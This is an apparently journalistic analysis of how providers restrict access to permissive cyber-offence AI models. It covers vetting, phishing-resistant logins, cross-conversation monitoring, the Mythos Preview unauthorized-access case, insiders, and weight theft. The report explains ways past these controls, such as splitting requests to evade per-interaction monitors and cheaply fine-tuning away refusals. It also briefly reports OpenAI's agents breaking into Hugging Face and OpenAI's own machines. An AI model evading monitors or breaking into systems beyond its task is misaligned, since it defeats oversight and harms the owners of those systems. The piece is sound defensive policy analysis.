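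| Test, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws, out of 41, that the model used to run its own code on the target | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 scored 32.2% without completing any exploits. Its score may not be comparable with the figures OpenAI publishes for its own models. Security professionals most need a model that refuses less when they are turning a flaw into a complete exploit, and in July the open-weight models were weakest at that task.

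GLM-5.3 came out a month later and was considerably better. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically to find flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments, and was worried enough about the result to hold back the weights for two weeks. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws, about one point below the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber from June. Within two months, a model that anyone can download had nearly caught up with a permissive variant on that test. GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

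*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) is the most realistic test so far. It studied the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines, when an attacker can use the fix to find the flaw. Using only information available when each version came out, GLM-5.3 built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer in all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. No provider's safeguards intervened, although Ament and colleagues had described the work as a security exercise.

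An attacker with GLM-5.3 would not have needed a permissive variant to attack Firefox. However, the low price does not include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, and a similar amount on Google Chrome, where the attacks failed. They warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed against Chrome. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is one candidate, although Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training. So for the best-defended targets, a permissive variant may still give attackers help that a free model does not.

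### What attackers have chosen so far

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had previously forecast that most threat groups other than the most capable would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. In November 2026, it said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to others. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

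If ordinary precautions would have stopped most of these attacks, most of the attackers did not need a highly skilled model, and a permissive variant would have helped them little. But some attackers want closed models enough to buy resold access to them, even though open ones are available.

The release of GLM-5.3 also served as a rough natural experiment. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, some commentators said it would be a disaster if criminals got hold of it. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 has since reached that level of capability, and that the result looks more like existing trouble speeding up than a sudden jump. He first made this argument a few weeks before a wave of serious flaw disclosures in October. At the end of that month, he still largely held the view but said he was nervous about it, and that "fine"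 was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker still has to get victims to visit the page. This is a reason to expect both permissive variants and open-weight models to do less harm than their test scores suggest. But two months is a short time to judge by, because victims may take longer than that to discover an intrusion and often can't tell which model the intruder used.

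### Does restriction mainly handicap defenders?

Some security researchers conclude from this that restricting closed models does more harm than good. Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restrictions on the best closed models hold attackers back only a little and defenders a lot. By his account, attackers already have open-weight models that are only a few months behind, and can make them more useful than closed models by removing the safety training and training them further in attack. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams would monitor and block them. He also argues that skilled attackers have less to gain from AI than defenders do, because they can already get into almost any organisation by traditional means. Defenders, he adds, outnumber attackers, have far more computing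 power, and can check their own software before they release it.

Saxe would make advanced security capabilities widely available in closed models, but keep monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse. He disagrees with OpenAI mainly about whether customers should have to prove who they are first.

Saxe's claim about open-weight models has held up well. The NCSC found attackers using them, and the Firefox experiment showed that these models can do serious work. His claim that attackers will mostly avoid closed models looks weaker, given the market in resold access. He also wrote that AI had caused no crisis so far, but that was in July, before attacks rose in the autumn. In another article, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects privately run models to change the criminal economy deeply, with hackers supervising teams of AI agents. That supports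 his view that closed models are the wrong target, but it also implies that many criminals have much to gain from AI, even if the most skilled do not.

The handicap is also smaller under trusted access than under a ban, since defenders can apply. It falls mainly on defenders, such as volunteers and small organisations, who struggle to pass the checks or don't know in advance that they will need to. Nobody has published figures on how many legitimate applicants are turned away or give up, so the overall loss of security is unknown.

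### What a few months' lead is worth

Supporters of restricted release reply that even a short lead is valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models preparation time. Fasano and colleagues say Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, let defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Glasswing began.

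How much a lead helps depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so they can fix a great deal during a lead of several months. A hospital with old equipment may take longer than that to install a single fix. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who says that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He is arguing against open release, but hospitals' slowness also limits what they can gain from a lead.

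The lead also means that a variant's marginal risk is highest when it comes out and falls as open-weight models catch up. If the gap stayed at six to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Cyber would appear in May or June 2027. By then OpenAI would probably have released a better variant, whose marginal risk would also be high.

Models may also gain more skill in six months than they used to. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. Kimi K3 completed it in July, in one of ten attempts. By December, Astra could reliably break into the much better defended Zero Energy network, which AISI describes as a rapid advance since April. AISI has declined to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made this spring.

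### Skill that no substitute has

Another reply to Saxe is that the variants' extra security training may make them more capable than anything an attacker could get elsewhere. But Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find many of the flaws that models like Mythos were finding, which suggests that an attacker might not need a special model to find them.

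The argument from extra training is stronger when the attacker's alternative is an open-weight model than when it is a jailbroken one. GPT-6 Cyber is well ahead of the open-weight models, but it owes most of that lead to Astra, so a successful jailbreak of Astra would give an attacker nearly all of it. OpenAI also isn't the only company that does this kind of training, as Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3 shows. A substitute may still lack GPT-6 Cyber's reliability over long tasks and its willingness to attack live servers.

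### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose that 5,000 accounts have access to a permissive variant and that 0.2% of them fall into the wrong hands each year, whether through theft or poor vetting. That makes 10 accounts. If monitoring stops 80% of these cases before any harm occurs, 2 remain. If a substitute would have served the attacker as well in 70% of the remaining cases, the variant is responsible for the other 30%:

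5,000 × 0.002 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.6 added cases a year

That is about three cases every five years. The company knows how many accounts it has, but the other three inputs are uncertain. The table shows what happens when each of them varies over a wide range, also invented, while the rest stay the same:

| Assumption | Range | Added cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that fall into the wrong hands | 0.02% to 2% | 0.06 to 6 |
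| Cases that monitoring stops | 95% to 50% | 0.15 to 1.5 |
| Cases in which a substitute would have served | 95% to 0% | 0.1 to 2 |

The result depends most on the rate of wrongful access, because a rare event could easily be ten times more or less common than assumed. The dispute over substitutes matters less than the attention it gets suggests. If no substitute were ever good enough, the total would rise only from 0.6 to 2, though it would fall to zero if Saxe were right in every case.

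A small error in the monitoring figure can change the total a lot. If monitoring stopped 70% of cases instead of 80%, the share that got through would rise from 20% to 30%, and the total would rise by half, to 0.9. Lowering the substitute figure by ten points instead would raise the total by only a third.

The calculation also treats the three rates as unrelated, which is probably too optimistic. An attacker who could do the job with a free model has little reason to get a vetted account, so those who get one are more likely to want something the substitutes can't provide. If a substitute would have served only 30% of them, the total would be 1.4 instead of 0.6.

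The sum also leaves out severity, since it counts a defaced website and a shut-down hospital as one case each. Suppose that one case in twenty causes $500 million of damage and the others $1 million each. The average is then about $26 million a case, nearly all of it from the rare disaster. At that average, 0.6 cases a year would cost about $16 million. The cost could be higher, because this estimate treats the added cases as typical. They are more likely to involve well-defended targets, against which a substitute would not have been good enough, and a successful attack on one of those could do far more damage than average.

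## How could the wrong person come to use it?

How much harm a permissive variant adds depends heavily on how often attackers get access to it. An attacker can lie on the application, take over an approved customer's account, or buy access from someone who has it. An approved customer can also become an attacker later. OpenAI's checks range from requiring applicants to submit an identity document to monitoring what customers do, and each check blocks some of these routes but leaves others open.

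### What an applicant has to show

An individual who wants trusted access must be at least 18, hold a paid account and pass an identity check run by Persona, an outside verification company. Biometric Update reports that the check covers a government identity document and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. This keeps out anonymous users and makes it harder for someone OpenAI has removed to come back under the same name. It also gives the police a name to follow up after an attack. But a criminal with a genuine passport and no record will pass, and so will someone who applies on a criminal's behalf for a fee. An identity document also doesn't show whether its owner works in security.

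To learn why an applicant wants the model, OpenAI may ask about their organisation, its security capabilities and the defensive work it plans to do. Companies go through a "Know Your Business" check by Persona, then OpenAI's own review of their suitability. These checks should stop someone who invents an employer, but they are less likely to stop a registered front company. US prosecutors said in 2018 that the criminal group FIN7 had run a front company called Combi Security, which posed as a security-testing firm and helped the group recruit hackers. A company like that would have a plausible reason to ask for a model that helps users break into computer systems.

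Customers must also promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse covers dual-use work done without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. A promise won't deter someone willing to break criminal law. It probably has more effect on legitimate firms that are careless about paperwork, and it gives OpenAI clear grounds for ending their access. OpenAI's published onboarding steps don't ask customers to submit the owner's written permission for each test, so the company usually has only the customer's word that a test is authorised.

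What an applicant gets depends on the tier. These are the main differences between the routes, according to OpenAI's help pages and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*:

| | Individual, Blue | Organisation, Red | Organisation, GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what OpenAI checks | The person's identity | The business and its suitability | The same, with separate approval for the model |
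| Login | Physical security key | The organisation's single sign-on | Single sign-on, and approved network addresses for direct software access |
| Access | Relaxed refusals on some general models | Also GPT-5.6-Cyber, and relaxed refusals on Astra | Also GPT-6 Cyber |

The tiers limit the damage from a mistake in vetting individuals. With a few exceptions, individuals can't get Red, so a fraudster who passes the identity check gets only Blue. Blue is still useful to an attacker, because trusted access was enough to get a working React exploit in OpenAI's May demonstration. To reach the retrained models, the fraudster has to set up a convincing organisation or get inside a real one.

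Getting inside a real organisation may be easier than faking one. Once OpenAI has approved an organisation to use its most permissive models, the customer's administrators choose which employees get access. OpenAI's published steps include verifying the business but don't mention checking each employee's identity, so OpenAI relies on the customer to vet the people who use the models.

### The price of a stricter check

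Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. A check catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones, so it admits 5 malicious applicants and turns away 495 honest ones (5% of 9,900). The check reduces the malicious share from one in 100 applicants to about one in 1,900 approved users, but 84% of the people it rejects are honest.

The company can make the check stricter or more lenient. The other rows in this table are also invented:

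| Check | Attackers caught | Honest applicants rejected | Attackers admitted | Defenders turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 1% | 20 | 99 |
| Standard | 95% | 5% | 5 | 495 |
| Strict | 99% | 15% | 1 | 1,485 |

Moving from the lenient check to the standard one turns away about 26 more defenders for each extra attacker kept out, and moving from standard to strict turns away about 248. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how much harm an admitted attacker could do, which is a good reason to be stricter about Red than about Blue.

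Giving rejected applicants a second chance also lets in more attackers. If everyone the standard check rejected could try once more, with the same odds, about 470 of the 495 defenders would get in, but the number of attackers let in would double from 5 to 10. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt. Its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it, which makes it harder for attackers to learn how to pass but also leaves honest applicants without an explanation.

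The example treats mistakes as random, and they probably aren't. The attackers who pass are probably those with the money and patience to prepare, so the 5 admitted could be more dangerous than most of the 95 caught. Wrongful rejections also affect some people more than others. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an applicant with Russian citizenship who has lived in Estonia since birth says they bought a security key for €94, but the system kept rejecting photographs of their Estonian residence permit. Another user lost access on 7 July when a paid plan lapsed and couldn't regain it after renewing, even with documents that OpenAI had accepted before. People go to a thread like this to complain, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

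### Logging in

An attacker can steal an approved user's account rather than apply for access. The usual method is phishing, in which the attacker lures the victim to a fake website that records their login. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals who used its most capable and permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that allows only phishing-resistant login methods.

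In July OpenAI added a requirement for a physical security key. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reported that individual members without a key by 1 September would return to standard access to the ordinary models. OpenAI's help pages now list 1 October as the deadline for existing members.

A physical key holds a secret that never leaves the device. When the user logs in, the key signs a one-time message tied to the website's real address, so anything a fake site collects is useless on the real one. Passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager don't count towards OpenAI's requirement. OpenAI has also made it harder for an attacker to get in by pretending to have lost the key. Support staff can't reset the login, and a user who starts account recovery has to wait 48 hours.

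This should stop most theft of individual accounts. It doesn't help if the owner lends out the account, or if malware on the owner's computer sends requests after they log in. API keys are a separate weakness. Software that uses the models directly identifies itself with an API key, a string of text that works for anyone who copies it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts such requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key is useless elsewhere. The onboarding guide lists no such rule for GPT-5.6-Cyber, although that model also refuses very little.

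The physical-key rule covers individuals, who mostly can't get the permissive variants. Organisations with Red access have to use single sign-on, where employees log in through their employer's system. In May, OpenAI allowed organisations to attest that their own system resisted phishing. A bank's login may well be stronger than anything OpenAI would require, but a small consultancy's may not be. OpenAI says it verifies the required security setup before an organisation can use GPT-6 Cyber.

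### Misuse spread over several conversations

Once someone has access to the model, the provider has to judge them by what they do, and single messages are often too ambiguous for that. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Together, the questions might be preparation for an attack. They might also come from a penetration tester, so even the full pattern doesn't prove bad intent, but it gives the provider a reason to look more closely.

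To see such a pattern, the provider needs some record of the earlier conversation. Many business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately. An attacker could therefore get past them by splitting an operation into harmless-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit the use of its permissive models where it could not see what they were being used for.

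Anthropic responded to the same problem by requiring business customers of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let it keep their data for 30 days. It expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers" and a risk to its business if competitors didn't follow. It has since moved to soften the rule by letting these customers keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Retention also creates a security risk, because defenders' prompts can contain details of flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and 30 days of them would be valuable to an attacker.

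OpenAI's alternative is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a suspected problem, and its staff can't read the content even after an alert. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention generally have to use this system.

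The customer receives the full alert and can investigate. This works well if the suspect is one employee at an honest company, because the employer knows which tests it has authorised. If the company itself is a front, the attackers receive the alert and learn that OpenAI has noticed something.

OpenAI also has to decide how to handle alerts when it can't read the conversations behind them. In the vetting example, the standard check approved 9,410 people, 5 of them attackers. Suppose monitoring flags 80% of the attackers and 1% of the defenders. It then flags 4 attackers and 94 defenders, so about one alert in 25 points to an attacker. A provider that could read the conversations might clear many of the 94 defenders fairly quickly. One that sees only a category and a severity score has to ask the customer, cut people off on weak evidence, or take no action on most alerts.

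### The Mythos Preview case

The best-documented failure of restricted access involves Claude Mythos Preview, which was also restricted to trusted customers, though it isn't a permissive variant. Anthropic announced it with Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. About 50 organisations were to get access.

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They belonged to a Discord channel that collected information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg's source was anonymous, but the group backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration.

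SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member of the group that gained access worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and had login credentials for that work. The group guessed Mythos's web address from the way Anthropic had named other models, using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

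Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a supplier's environment, and had found no sign that the activity went beyond that supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems. The group was able to use the model, but there is no report that it obtained a copy of the weights, so some headlines were misleading in saying it had leaked the model. Losing the weights would be much harder to undo than unauthorized use.

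The group reportedly did not use Mythos for hacking. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* says the group's members were building simple websites. They may have been curious hobbyists, but SiliconANGLE reports that they avoided offensive tasks so that they wouldn't be detected. If so, they expected Anthropic to be watching for attacks, and the monitoring did some good even though it didn't keep them out. It also suggests that the monitoring could miss anyone who behaved innocently. Anthropic did not say in its statement whether it had noticed the group before Bloomberg's report.

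Stricter identity checks would probably not have prevented this, because the contractor's employee had a real identity and a real job. A physical security key would probably not have helped either if the employee was willing to log in for the others. A list of which accounts could use which models, enforced by the server, would have been more useful, because guessing a model's address would not have given access to it. Monitoring might also have worked if it had covered who was using the model as well as what they asked, since it is odd for an account meant for evaluating models to be used for simple websites, even if every request is harmless.

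*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, as saying that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports him. If 5,000 people have access and each has only a one in 10,000 chance per year of sharing or losing it, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 39%. Lindner also said that China must already have the model. The case doesn't show that, but it would be unwise to assume that only the people who told a reporter got in.

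### Shared and resold access

The Discord group relied on a favour from one of its members, but other people sell access. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak, pass other people's requests through it, or build it into a product for outside users. Mitchell mentions criminal markets for accounts as one of the pressures behind the stricter login rules.

Those rules help against the sale of stolen accounts but do little against an approved customer who starts reselling access by forwarding other people's requests from the customer's own servers. OpenAI sees requests from the right account and an approved network address. Activity around the clock or a stream of unrelated targets might reveal the reseller. But a large consultancy with clients in several time zones would look much the same, so OpenAI would need to know whom the customer is working for.

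OpenAI said in April that it might see less directly who was making a request, and why, when access ran through another company's platform. It has since made GPT-5.6-Cyber available through Amazon's Bedrock service, but still requires its own approval. The NCSC's warning in November about illicitly resold access concerned AI models in general, so it isn't evidence that anyone is reselling access to a permissive variant.

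### Taking access away

A provider can cut off a hosted customer at any time. OpenAI does so automatically in some cases, for instance when an individual turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying key. This stops further use, but the user keeps any exploits they have already saved. A removed attacker could also get into another provider's programme unless the companies tell each other whom they have removed and why. Several people in the forum thread who wanted access for honest reasons say that they got into Anthropic's programme after OpenAI's had turned them away.

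In August 2026, five security researchers told TechCrunch that they had lost their trusted access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI blamed a technical error, told one researcher that "this was an issue on our end", and asked those affected to verify their identity again. It was natural to suspect a crackdown because the removals came in the same week that OpenAI announced it had paused some model training over security concerns.

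OpenAI's help page describes the episode a little differently. It says that OpenAI corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts, whose owners could reapply without any guarantee of approval. This suggests that the faulty process had let accounts through without a proper check and that OpenAI removed them all to be safe, since the obvious remedy for mistaken removals would have been to restore access. OpenAI has not said so outright, nor has it said how many accounts were involved. If this reading is right, some people had relaxed safeguards for a time without having passed the full check, and the five researchers lost access when OpenAI fixed the error.

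### Approved people who turn

The hardest person to stop is a genuine security professional who decides to commit a crime. Two recent American cases involved such professionals, who would have been strong candidates for trusted access, though neither case depended on an AI model.

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he took at least eight exploit components from his employer's secure network over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Court papers show that when Trenchant learned in 2024 that one of its products had leaked, it put Williams in charge of the investigation. In February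 2026 a judge sentenced him to just over seven years in prison.

Williams would have passed every check on an applicant. His identity, employer and purpose were genuine, and as general manager he might well have been the person who signed OpenAI's terms for the company. Monitoring the model's use would probably not have caught him either, because he stole finished work. If Trenchant's staff had used a permissive variant to write the exploits, the logs would have shown them doing their jobs, and Williams would have committed the crime later, when he copied the results. The controls that matter in such a case are the employer's, such as limits on who can copy files out of a secure network and a rule that nobody investigates a leak from their own department.

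The other case involved people whose job was to help victims of ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia, and Kevin Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs for clients of DigitalMint. In December 2025 both pleaded guilty to conspiring to extort American companies. The Justice Department said that between April and December 2023 they and a third man from the industry attacked several victims with BlackCat, ransomware whose operators supplied it to outside attackers for 20% of the ransoms. One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin.

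These men would also have passed identity checks. Monitoring would have had a better chance of catching them than of catching Williams, because they attacked companies that had not hired them. If they had used a permissive variant for the break-ins, their requests might have included the victims' names or network addresses, and someone who knew their employers' client lists could have noticed that the victims weren't clients. OpenAI doesn't ordinarily have such lists, and responders handle ransomware inside other companies' networks every day, so the requests alone might have looked normal. An employer with access to the logs would have been more likely to notice, at least if the men had used their work accounts. They might equally have avoided monitoring by using an open-weight model.

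Identity checks still help somewhat against insiders, because people have more to fear from an investigation if they know the provider has their real name and a record of their requests. The deterrent is weaker if nobody keeps that record. Two prosecutions are too few to establish how common such insiders are, but they show that even a senior job in security doesn't guarantee good intentions. Biology labs face the same problem with staff cleared to handle dangerous pathogens.

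### The AI company's own staff

Employees of the company that makes the model don't apply for trusted access. Some work with versions with fewer restrictions than any customer's, as when OpenAI tested Astra with its classifiers off. The company checks their identity and background when it hires them, but as with Williams, those checks show only that they were suitable at the time. An employee could use a model to write exploits for sale, or approve an accomplice's application. If the company keeps customers' prompts, an employee with access to them could also read about flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

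Monitoring could catch some of this, but only if the suspect can't switch it off. Someone who maintains the classifiers or the logs is in much the same position as Williams, who led the investigation into his own leak. The obvious precautions are to give the logs of staff use to a separate team and to require a second person's approval before anyone runs a model without its safeguards.

OpenAI has taken some steps that would help. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it reduced standing privileges, the permissions that staff or systems hold even when they don't need them, according to SentiSense. It did this mainly to contain its own models, but the change also limits what an employee, or a thief with an employee's password, can do. Private Safety Processing prevents OpenAI's staff from reading the content it covers, so a dishonest employee can't find customers' unfixed flaws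 there. It also makes it harder for staff to investigate a suspicious customer.

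## What would follow if the weights leaked?

OpenAI's checks on applicants, logins and conversations work only while the model runs on machines that OpenAI or a partner controls. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights could run the model without classifiers, monitoring or the risk of a ban, like the user of an open-weight model.

Nobody can recall leaked weights. The weights of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast, and would fit on a portable drive. Once someone posts a file that size, other people can host it elsewhere. A court can order a website to delete it but can't do much about the people who have already downloaded it. By contrast, OpenAI can close a stolen account once it notices the theft.

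The harm also depends on who has the weights. A spy agency would probably keep them to itself, so the model would have few users, most of them already skilled hackers. A public leak would help many criminals with less skill, and would be much like releasing an open-weight model early. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind, as Barry estimated, a leaked GPT-6 Cyber would be better than any free model for about that long. It could stay ahead for longer if someone trained it further.

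### What a thief gains from a permissive variant

A thief with Astra's weights could retrain it to stop refusing, so they may not need GPT-6 Cyber at all.

The newest cost figure comes from an April 2026 safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that an expert needed less than $500 of computing and about ten hours to cut the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5%. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), about 14 times as many as the Llama model's 70 billion, but the cost stayed in the hundreds of dollars.

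That is a trivial expense for anyone capable of stealing a leading model. A leak of one of OpenAI's permissive variants would therefore be worse than a leak of the general model underneath mainly because of the variant's specialised skill. For the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, the difference would be close to nothing, because OpenAI had trained the preview mostly to refuse less. It would be somewhat greater for the June version.

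A leak of GPT-6 Cyber would be even worse than a leak of Astra, because it is better at long, multi-step tasks, which would help someone who wanted the model to run an attack unattended. To get the same skill from Astra, a thief would have to build practice environments and pay for the training. But most of GPT-6 Cyber's ability comes from Astra, so a leak of Astra would be nearly as serious. OpenAI also has to run Astra for the general public, which probably means keeping its weights on many more machines.

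### Where this reasoning could fail

A model that has stopped refusing won't necessarily perform well. The Kimi K2.5 result is a refusal rate on standard tests, which provides little evidence of how well the altered model would carry out a long attack. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a published method that removes refusals while preserving the model's usefulness, but that doesn't establish what would happen with Astra. There is also no public measure of how well Astra attacks live servers, because it declined every task on RemoteExploitBench. If it attacks them badly, GPT-6 Cyber's weights are worth much more to a thief than Astra's.

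A developer could also make the general model give wrong answers once someone has stripped out its refusals, a defence that *Fool's Gold* proposes. It relies on evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so the defence can still act on the representation of harmfulness after the refusals are gone. This seems less promising for security than for other fields, because a thief can run an exploit and find out at once that it doesn't work, though it might still waste a lot of their time. OpenAI has not said that it uses anything like this.

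Researchers are trying to make models resist retraining, but have had limited success so far against attackers who adapt, according to *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning that material later than methods applied after the main training did. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* argues that such filtering may give little real protection. It would also suit Astra poorly, because defenders want the skills that the filtering would remove.

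### Where the copies are

During training, a developer regularly saves the weights in files called checkpoints. Checkpoints of a permissive variant are about as useful to a thief as the finished model, and a single project can produce many. The machines that answer customers' requests must also hold the weights in memory. Some AI company researchers have kept weights on their own laptops too, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, although the speaker expected companies to move all weights into data centres.

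Cloud partners add more places where weights are stored. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber through Amazon's Bedrock service, so Amazon's data centres presumably hold a copy. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber's first customers use it through OpenAI's software interface and its coding tool, Codex. These customers therefore never receive the weights.

Governments sometimes want a model on their own premises. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI has announced nothing similar for GPT-6 Cyber, but there would be demand for on-site copies. A power company may not want to send details of its control systems to an outside server, for much the same reason that Hugging Face preferred to analyse its attack log in-house. An on-site copy would solve that problem, but the safety of the weights would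 then depend on the customer's security.

### How well protected are they?

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security against them. Each level is meant to withstand a more capable attacker:

| Security level | Meant to withstand | Rough size of the operation |
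|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

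Level 3 security would stop most of the criminals who might sell or post a permissive variant, but not a determined government. Level 5 is still a goal. A proposal published by the think tank IFP calls for a national effort to reach it, and a draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* claims only that such a system "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers.

OpenAI tightened its protections in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists stronger protection and encryption for weights, isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company had already paused some training for two weeks to harden its systems, after its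 agents broke into Hugging Face and, in the same month, into some of OpenAI's research machines.

By the time Astra was released in September, OpenAI had said it encrypted the model's checkpoints and had tightened access to them. It also described limits on data leaving its network, alarms for weight theft, and a programme to address insider threats. The checkpoint measures cover models based on Astra, which should include GPT-6 Cyber. It's less clear how many of these protections apply to GPT-5.6-Cyber and earlier variants.

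Encryption protects a checkpoint in storage, because a thief who copies the file also needs the key. But a machine normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls that machine may still be able to take them. Nevo and colleagues recommend confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data while a program is using it. OpenAI's descriptions don't make clear whether it uses confidential computing.

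Limiting the speed of outgoing data works because the weights are such large files. A thief could copy 1.4 terabytes in about three hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about 13 days at ten megabits per second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described limits of this kind and a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights. The approval rule matters too, because a slower network doesn't stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a drive.

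None of these descriptions gives a RAND security level, and outsiders can't easily work one out from a list of measures. A company could have every control on the list and still have a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected machine.

Protecting the weights also doesn't protect the know-how used to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give some of it away. A rival that learned how OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber could apply the method to its own model, though this would take longer than copying the weights.

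### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of the weights of a leading closed model. The Discord group that got into Claude Mythos Preview is not known to have copied its weights.

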